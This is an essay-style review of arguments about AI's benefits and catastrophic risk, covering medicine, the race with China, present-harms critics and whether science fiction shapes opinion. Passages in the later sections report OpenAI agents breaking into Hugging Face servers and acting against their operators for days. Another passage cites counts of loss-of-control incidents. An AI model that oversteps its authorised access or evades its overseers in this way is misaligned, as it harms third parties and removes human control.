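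Some opponents of regulation find the evidence unsettling. R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), a column by Steven Greenhut, cites a British group's count of 1,664 real-world loss-of-control incidents in 2026 and compares the group's report to the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. Greenhut still opposes new rules, arguing that governments that struggle to fix a motor vehicle department's computers can't control systems that mystify even their creators. Even if he is right about governments, his argument gives little reason to worry less about the systems.

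### What Amodei expects

The most detailed account of the benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also takes the danger seriously. It describes what "powerful AI" could achieve in the five to ten years after its arrival. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two years later, in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and within days President Trump responded that AI would bring "more good than bad", as Hagstrom (2026) reports in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*.

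Amodei's central prediction is that such a system would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. He reasons that major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes or observe cells, drive more than half of all progress in biology, though perhaps only one comes each year. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could speed things up a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of others.

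If this is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei calls these guesses and expects many details to be wrong. In the essay's "dream scenario," poor countries' economies grow 20 percent a year. The essay puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person. At that growth rate, it would reach only about $5,000 after five years, but roughly $12,400, close to China's level, after ten.

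The weakest step in the argument is inferring that talent is scarce because few people make the discoveries. Those people may also have had the best laboratories, or luck. And more researchers don't always bring proportionally more progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping computer chips improving at their historic rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A million extra geniuses might speed up biology a great deal, but still by much less than tenfold.

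### What had arrived by late 2026

AI had met one part of Amodei's definition by late 2026, since it was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Progress was slower in medicine, which, unlike mathematics, needs cell cultures and patients.

AI's best-known success in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. By 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, compared with about 200,000 structures that researchers had worked out by experiment over several decades. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape saves researchers time, but patients benefit only when that knowledge leads to a treatment.

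AI has already helped save some lives. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might work against COVID-19 and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis medicine. In a British trial of about 8,000 hospital patients, 12 percent of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of the others. Doctors could start using it quickly because they already knew a good deal about its safety.

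Screening has also improved. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to ordinary mammography, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to a system in which AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader. The AI-supported system found 29 percent more cancers, and its radiologists did 44 percent less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, although a difference that small could be due to chance. The trial has not established whether fewer women die.

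New drugs take much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Going from target to candidate drug took about 18 months instead of the usual several years. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. But each group had only about 18 people.

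Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the wider record in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 succeeded, well above the historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but not yet much better than older methods at finding ones that treat a disease. The samples are small, and the drugs came from older AI systems than those of 2026.

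A drug typically spends about ten years in human trials and review, and fewer than one in ten drugs that enter trials win approval. Amodei blames part of the delay on bureaucracy but thinks the main cause is that most drugs barely work. Weak effects take large trials to detect, and a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, so better drugs would move faster. Regulators cleared the first COVID vaccines within about nine months of the start of human trials, and Amodei argues that two months would have been enough. Even with greater intelligence, researchers could not observe a drug's ten-year side effects in one year.

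Manufacturing can delay a treatment even after approval. Semaglutide, the weight-loss and diabetes drug sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, was in short supply in the United States from 2022 until early 2025 because production could not keep up with demand. CAR-T, a cancer therapy Amodei admires, requires a laboratory to re-engineer each patient's immune cells. When trials or manufacturing limit how soon a treatment reaches patients, pausing the development of more powerful AI for a year delays the treatment by less than a year. Faster trials and more factories would also save lives without adding any risk from superintelligence.

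### Which systems, and for whom

All the medical successes above came from specialized tools, which a ban on superintelligence would not affect. Such a ban would therefore put at risk only the lives that specialized tools and today's general models would fail to save. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports Huang's view that a godlike AI is not coming soon and that people should make the most of AI in the meantime. If he is right, banning superintelligence would sacrifice little for years.

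Amodei has the best reply. The tenfold speedup depends on AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments and directs laboratories, and he regards AlphaFold as a narrow tool that only points the way. Some early evidence supports this. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, built on a general language model, took two days to propose a hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same hypothesis and had not yet published it, although one of the team's earlier papers contained an important clue. But the caution-first side most fears this kind of AI, which pursues long projects by itself and gives people instructions. The same systems may bring the largest benefits and the largest dangers, unless something like Bengio's "Scientist AI" can provide most of the benefits without acting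 on its own.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues against regulating AI as a single technology because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense, and modified versions of existing laws can deal with each use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal essay, similarly argues that the urge to legislate on new technology is often stronger than the justification for it. But Lind's point also supports the case for delay, because if AI really is many separate things, a government can stop one kind without stopping the rest.

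Advocates of caution reply that delayed benefits are not lost, but this assumes that the pause will end. People tend to stick with existing rules, and Amodei names nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. In an online exchange about *Safe Accelerationism Manifesto*, one commenter replied that even a century's delay matters little compared with a lower risk of extinction. Like Bostrom's calculations, that argument depends on how much future generations count.

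The people who gain may also not be the ones put at risk. A 70-year-old with cancer has good reason to accept some danger for a quick cure, while a healthy child has more years to lose and can wait longer. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but extinction would affect those countries immediately. Andreessen replies that companies profit by selling to everyone, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value their technologies create. That is a good reason to expect the benefits to spread eventually, but people in Malawi would still have no say in whether to take the risk.

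### If one country waits

Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China will dominate AI, because its government uses the technology to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. He borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports a commercial version of this argument. Huang warned that overreacting to "science fiction" fears could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge. Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, through a coalition that would secure its own chip supply, restrict its adversaries' access and share the benefits with countries that join.

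If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would carry on, so much of the risk would remain, and the country that took the lead might be less willing to share the benefits. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a joint halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Lowry expects China to cheat, and Andreessen thinks enforcement would require totalitarian control, because AI is only "math and code". That describes small models well, but training the most advanced ones takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Few companies can make these chips, and they use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could plausibly count them, although this will get harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

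The argument also assumes that the winner controls what it builds. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, each government has reason to race whatever the other does, even if both would be safer going slowly. But if that country will probably lose control of the superintelligence, neither gains by winning, and each would stop if it trusted the other to stop too. Andreessen can assume the first case because he doesn't believe that AI can have goals. Someone who is unsure has to weigh the risk of a Chinese victory against the risk of a disaster, which racing makes more likely because companies that fear falling behind have less time for safety tests.

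A lead can also leave time for testing. A company six months ahead of its Chinese rivals could test for four months and still finish first. This is one reason to deny China advanced chips, as Amodei wants. Huang, whose company would lose the sales, argues that export bans mostly push China to develop its own chips. Even if the bans work, they make AI safer only if American companies use the extra time for testing, and a company racing another American company may feel it has no time to test.

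## The case that doom and salvation are both the wrong story

Governments racing to build superintelligence and campaigners who want to ban it both assume that it could be built. People who hold the present-harms view reject that assumption. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is inevitable and will be powerful and autonomous. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) repeats the book's verdict that the two camps are "two sides of the same coin".

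### Harm already under way

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is among the best-known holders of this view. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper, written with Bender and others, about bias and energy use in large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

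People on this side point to harms done to identifiable people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and Gebru doubts that they are necessary, according to *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026).

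None of these harms requires a brilliant machine, and some come from machines that work badly. Talk of godlike AI could make those harms worse, since a police officer who thinks the software is superhuman has less reason to check its answer. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people overestimate the danger of a machine wiping out humanity and underestimate the loss of privacy and the spread of deepfakes, partly because engineers share vocabulary with philosophers and science fiction writers. To an engineer, an "autonomous" system runs without a person operating it, while to a philosopher, an autonomous being sets its own rules.

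### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts a company's claims about what its product can do but recasts the promised benefit as a threat. His complaint is largely about fellow academics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his 2024 argument that they prefer to study fashionable technologies hardly anyone uses yet, rather than those now causing harm.

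After Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, several writers used the idea to criticize the AI industry. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds like it deserves a massive share of society's resources. The danger even becomes a reason to build it, because conscientious developers can say that worse people will otherwise build it first. Coxon had described Anthropic's reasoning in much the same way.

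Seymour also argues that a language model doesn't have goals any more than a thermostat does. In Seymour's view, researchers may describe its behavior as if it had goals, but they are wrong to treat that description as a cause that could produce further goals, such as survival. Philosophers do draw this distinction, but it offers little protection, because agents can break into servers whether or not they "really" want anything, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

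*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Ball's October essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, adds that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by journalists who assume that the builders know best. The complaint about journalists is fair, since they seldom asked what a training researcher knows about the collapse of civilizations. But the claim that the industry imposed the story is poor history, because Turing voiced the same fear long before there was an AI industry, and Ball's own examples include Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who were not selling AI.

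### Are the warnings marketing?

Seymour claims that such warnings help to sell AI even when the people making them are sincere, and does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. The claim needs explaining, because companies with dangerous products usually deny the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. If warnings work as advertising, we should expect companies to make them while they have little to lose by it and to stop once the warnings start to hurt their business.

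Some of OpenAI's record is consistent with the claim that AI companies' warnings serve their own interests. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying that people might misuse it. The decision brought the model far more attention than it would otherwise have had, and OpenAI had no product sales to lose. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the U.S. Senate to license the most capable models. Time magazine reported that OpenAI was also lobbying to soften the European Union's AI Act. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

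Other decisions look like bad marketing. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model planned for October after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters. A reputation for care also has commercial value, but giving up the lead in a new market to gain one is expensive.

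A company's support for regulation is harder to interpret, because regulation can hurt the company or protect it from smaller rivals. Vice President JD Vance takes the suspicious view and has made a "Trojan horse" accusation. The slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026 can be read either way. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the idea within days. A company gives up nothing by agreeing until somebody slows down, and if all the leading companies slow down together, none loses customers to the others.

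*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) points out that AI could kill everyone even if AI executives are trying to fool the public. People who sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, but houses still burn down. The claim that executives use fear as marketing is a good reason not to take their estimates on trust, but it doesn't weaken the arguments of Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, who would gain little from an AI boom.

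### Does talk of doom distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read five about immediate harms such as bias, some read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

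Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But the headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

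One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was needed because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four would pass by chance even if headlines had no effect. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

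The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the study doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, and being asked about bias reminds people of it. They could also give every danger the top rating. Editors, funders and legislatures have limited space, money and time, so they may have to neglect one danger to attend to another, and the experiments didn't test such choices. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

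The evidence about those institutions is mostly anecdotal. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, notes that concern about existential risk from AI had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, where time is certainly scarce. Yet in 2023 *Nature*'s editors demanded less talk of doomsday and more about present risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also said exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. And the European Union finished its AI Act, which deals largely with uses of AI such as hiring and policing, after a year in which extinction was often in the news. As for funding, a grant to study extinction takes money from research on bias only if the donor would otherwise have funded that research, rather than, say, work on malaria.

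### Shared pictures of the future

A story could steer institutions without changing any individual's survey answers. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls shared stories of this kind sociotechnical imaginaries, which she defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". In other words, people come to agree on what a technology is for and where it is heading, and then write budgets and laws to fit.

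*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each camp: *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy. It examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays and how much people can still change. MIRI fears extinction and wants a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen wants growth and trusts markets to spread it. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to have the right to refuse it.

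Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, presenting the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. In DAIR's text, that future is one in which AI deepens existing inequality. They think this determinism narrows the choices governments consider, and they see it in policy too. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model, as though danger simply grew with computing power, and the EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance.

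The charge of determinism seems overstated. A doctor who says a patient will die without surgery is not denying that anyone has a choice, and MIRI would have little reason to campaign for an off switch if it thought nobody could use it. Three texts are also too few to represent three movements. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, so they have found a resemblance between manifestos and laws but haven't proved that one shaped the other.

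They would prefer governments to record the harm AI actually does, compensate victims and revise the rules as evidence comes in. This works if societies have the chance to learn from their mistakes, and the caution-first side doubts they would have that chance with superintelligence.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give reasons to expect there will be time to learn. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

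A new method, such as the language model, has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organizations have to reorganize around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years from Thomas Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

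Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting an infection the doctor hasn't noticed. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool.

Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, uses the internet as a model. When worms and viruses began to spread, defenders improved browsers, patched software and paid people to report flaws rather than restricting access to computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan would help schools, hospitals and power grids find their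 own security holes. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use a chatbot.

They also add to the list of harms from a false alarm, which so far has consisted mainly of late cures and lost growth. They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would mean licensing models, restricting those that anyone can download and perhaps controlling where researchers travel. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, although enriched uranium can be tracked. They think AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals catch up within months. The United States tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the controls, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

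Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest when the danger is misuse. They object to drastic measures partly because these burden companies that are not directly responsible for the harm. That is reasonable when a criminal misuses a model, but if the model itself escapes control, its developer is responsible. Resilience also works only if people survive the disaster. And advanced chips are something of a bottleneck, at least for training the largest models. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers, unlike hospitals, need not wait for slow institutions to adopt AI, and that the American government has been poor at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

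Narayanan and Kapoor, like the present-harms critics, reject the story of a machine that decides its own future. But DAIR asks whether some systems should exist at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be very useful and want to remove obstacles to its beneficial use. A government could still follow both groups' advice on present harms. As a review in Jotwell notes, the argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

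### After the break-in

The Hugging Face incident was awkward for the present-harms view. Bender and Hanna had written in their book that the evidence for doomers' scenarios was thin or even "nonexistent". That is still defensible for extinction, but not for the narrower claim that AI agents can act against their operators' intentions, on a large scale and for days before anyone at the company notices. Bender and colleagues recommend an article by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". OpenAI certainly deserves blame for lowering safeguards and ignoring warning signs, but its negligence doesn't mean the danger from the models is imaginary.

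The incident also gave this side a useful example, because loss of control now had a victim and a company to hold responsible, like the other harms on its list. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, argues for more oversight of the companies that build AI models, which people could support whether they fear extinction or biased software. Left-wing opinion has split. Two days before Seymour's essay, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

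The evidence from 2026 was mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In May, they could point to average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent, as one would expect if AI spreads slowly. AI's series of mathematical proofs is also consistent with their view, which allows for AI methods improving at any speed. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they challenged Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system for about $900, noting that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines. But they acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

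The break-in partly supports their case for resilience, because the victim caught the attack before OpenAI's monitoring did. It fits less well with their claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they reached another company's servers, and no hospital, factory or government office had to adopt them first.

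## Does science fiction change what the public thinks of AI?

People on all sides of the debate tend to assume that films shape public opinion about AI. Andreessen and Huang blame fiction for much of the alarm, and critics who care most about present harms think it focuses attention on the wrong kinds of AI. The assumption raises three separate questions: whether people who watch such films fear AI more than other people do, whether the films cause the fear, and whether the fear changes what people want governments to do. The answers can differ, because worried people may choose frightening films, and a film may frighten people without changing the policies they support.

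Researchers have studied parts of this question since about 2013. They have found that labels and pictures from fiction do little by themselves to change people's views, but they have hardly tested whole films.

### Viewers and everyone else

Surveys disagree about whether science fiction fans are more afraid of AI. Paul Brewer, a communication researcher, said in a University of Delaware announcement that fans were "particularly favorable toward developing AI technology", which he found fascinating because films so often make AI the villain. But when the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, people who had seen many science fiction films were more likely to oppose them, they report in Good Authority, a political science website.

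Both findings could be right, since someone can like chatbots and still not want armed robots. But neither shows that films changed anyone's mind, because the viewers chose what to watch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women favor AI regardless of what they watch, and that men watch more science fiction.

| | Heavy viewers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
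| **100 men** | 40, of whom 20 favor AI | 60, of whom 30 favor AI |
| **100 women** | 20, of whom 6 favor AI | 80, of whom 24 favor AI |
| **Share in favor** | 26 of 60, or 43 percent | 54 of 140, or 39 percent |

Heavy viewers look more favorable even though the films have had no effect. A real effect can also disappear this way. If the films had lowered support by five percentage points among both the men and the women who watched them, 23 of the 60 viewers (38 percent) would favor AI. That is almost the same share as among everyone else, so a pollster would conclude that films make no difference.

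For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. After adjusting for sex, education, income, politics, religious attendance and several other traits, they found that watching science fiction predicted neither people's support for AI in March nor how their support changed by autumn. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in how often people watched went with 0.02 points more support by autumn, which is indistinguishable from zero.

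Surveying the same people twice is better than comparing different people in a single survey, but it can detect only changes that happen between the two surveys. If *The Terminator* frightened someone in 1991, their answer in March 2020 already reflected that fear.

Brewer and colleagues did find that science fiction mattered in combination with other habits. Among frequent viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for people who regularly talked about technology with friends and family, and 2.65 for those who never did. By contrast, among people who followed technology news closely, frequent viewers ended up more favorable than people who did not watch science fiction, at 2.89 against 2.30. The researchers suggest that people talk mostly about the menacing machines, while the news at the time was mostly positive about AI. They had predicted the result for news but not the direction of the effect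 for conversation. All these combinations together explained less than 1 percent of the differences in people's later opinions, so they are at best a lead for further research.

In 2022, Karim Nader and colleagues published another survey, of 1,222 Americans, which found that people's beliefs about AI in entertainment correlated with their beliefs about real AI. Those who thought films portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot. The survey doesn't show whether films gave them these ideas, because someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will also find *The Terminator* more realistic.

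Comparing viewers with nonviewers also assumes that the film hasn't influenced the nonviewers. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a student in Budapest who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People who never saw the film still pick up its story from jokes, news photographs and conversation. If the story affects everybody about equally, viewers and nonviewers will give similar answers however large the effect is.

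### Labels and pictures

Experiments avoid the problem of choice by randomly assigning what people see. In 2013 a coalition of activist groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and critics accused it of choosing a name to scare the public. Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. Half of them answered a question about weapons worded in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". Carpenter also asked whether they supported a campaign for a ban, using the term "autonomous weapons" for half of them and "killer robots" for the rest.

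Overall, 55 percent opposed the weapons and 26 percent supported them. The wording made almost no difference. Carpenter concluded in a post for Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, that campaigners were channeling public concern rather than manufacturing it.

The result is good evidence against a large effect. With 500 people in each group, though, chance could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points, so the label might still change the views of a few people in a hundred. Both versions of the question also described machines that kill on their own, which may have been enough to remind people of the film. One person who was unsure about the weapons wrote that they sounded like "the terminator in real life". Most opponents gave other reasons, mainly that machines cannot match human judgment in a complicated situation.

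Young and Carpenter then tested whether reminding people of films would make them more hostile to the weapons. They asked 1,000 participants about the weapons and about which science fiction films they had seen, putting the film question first for half of them. Good Authority reports that the reminder had no significant effect on the public as a whole, and neither did the words "killer robots". It did make the most devoted fans more opposed than they already were, which suggests that films mainly influence people who have watched a lot of them. But devoted fans were a small part of the sample, and results for small groups often fail to replicate.

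In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used the same March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans to vary both what people read about AI and which pictures they saw. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a second read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements and a fourth read neither. Within each group, people saw pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly real robots, two film villains or no picture. The villains were a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from a 2015 *Avengers* film.

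Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

The text had a small effect. People who read only the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read only the frightening one averaged 2.41, and those who read neither averaged 2.50. The gap between hopeful and frightening text was 0.17 standard deviations. This means a random reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favorable than a random reader of the frightening one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the text had no effect.

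The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people were unsure how to interpret a picture until they read a matching sentence.

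That explanation is plausible, but the half-point gap probably overstates the effect. The experiment had 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither text nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 groups that size would typically differ by about 0.3 points. The gap also reflects a change in both text and picture. People who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening sentence scored 0.19 points below the average for everyone who read that sentence.

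All these experiments have a deeper problem. By 2020, Americans had lived with *The Terminator* for 36 years, including those in the experiment who were shown no picture. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of one more reminder of Skynet. We would expect that effect to be tiny whether the film had never influenced anybody or had influenced nearly everybody long ago.

### Whole films

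A film holds people's attention for two hours and gives them characters to care about, so it might influence them more than a logo does. Stories in general do persuade people. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled experiments on narrative persuasion and found a correlation of just under 0.2 between receiving a story and holding attitudes in line with it. That effect is modest, but larger than that of Bingaman's sentences.

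In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students either *Robot and Frank* (2012), a full-length film about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comparable film without robots. On a five-point scale, students who had seen the robot film scored a full point higher on how clear an idea they had of what such machines could do for old people. They were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, a difference that could easily be chance, and two weeks later the difference was 0.12 points.

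Appel and colleagues nonetheless conclude that science fiction can make people more accepting of robots, because they found an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their own values, and those who felt this were more willing to use them. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later steps are correlations. Someone who already likes robots will naturally say both that robots fit their values and that they would use one.

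The sample was also small. With about 28 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is far larger than the effect stories usually have. The film may have made robots more acceptable, but the experiment was too small to show it. *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, and the researchers note that stories about dangerous technology might have the opposite effect.

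The best evidence that dark fiction can change political attitudes comes from stories without hostile AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which depicts nightmarish future societies. In the first, which had about 270 participants, some read passages and watched scenes from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young rebels fight a tyrannical government, while the rest saw nothing. Those who saw the fiction were about eight percentage points more likely to say that radical acts such as armed rebellion could be justified. A violent action film did not produce this effect in a later experiment, so violence on screen alone does not explain it.

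Jones and Paris had also expected such stories to make people trust the government less or feel powerless, but they found no evidence of either. The stories seem to have changed what people think it is acceptable to do to a tyrant, without persuading them that they live under one. If that carries over to AI, a Skynet film might make drastic action against a dangerous machine seem more acceptable without making such a machine seem more likely. This is a guess, since the heroes in these experiments were fighting human rulers.

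A British study of a disaster film points in a similar direction. In 2004, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned filmgoers before and after *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change freezes much of the Northern Hemisphere within days. Their paper, *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), reports that viewers came out more worried about climate change but less inclined to think it would cause extreme events. An AI film could likewise make viewers more worried about AI but less inclined to expect a catastrophe. That would give some support both to people who think such films raise the alarm and to people who think they make it look silly.

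### What people picture

Interviews and surveys can show how people use a film's story, but they cannot measure the film's effect. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, 30 before ChatGPT's release and 30 about two years after it. None studied a technical subject, and 45 did not like science fiction. Yet 50 of the 60 brought it up without prompting. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them still referred to it.

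The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they expected to happen. The students imagined bad futures easily, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were mostly vague promises of better healthcare or conveniences like robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

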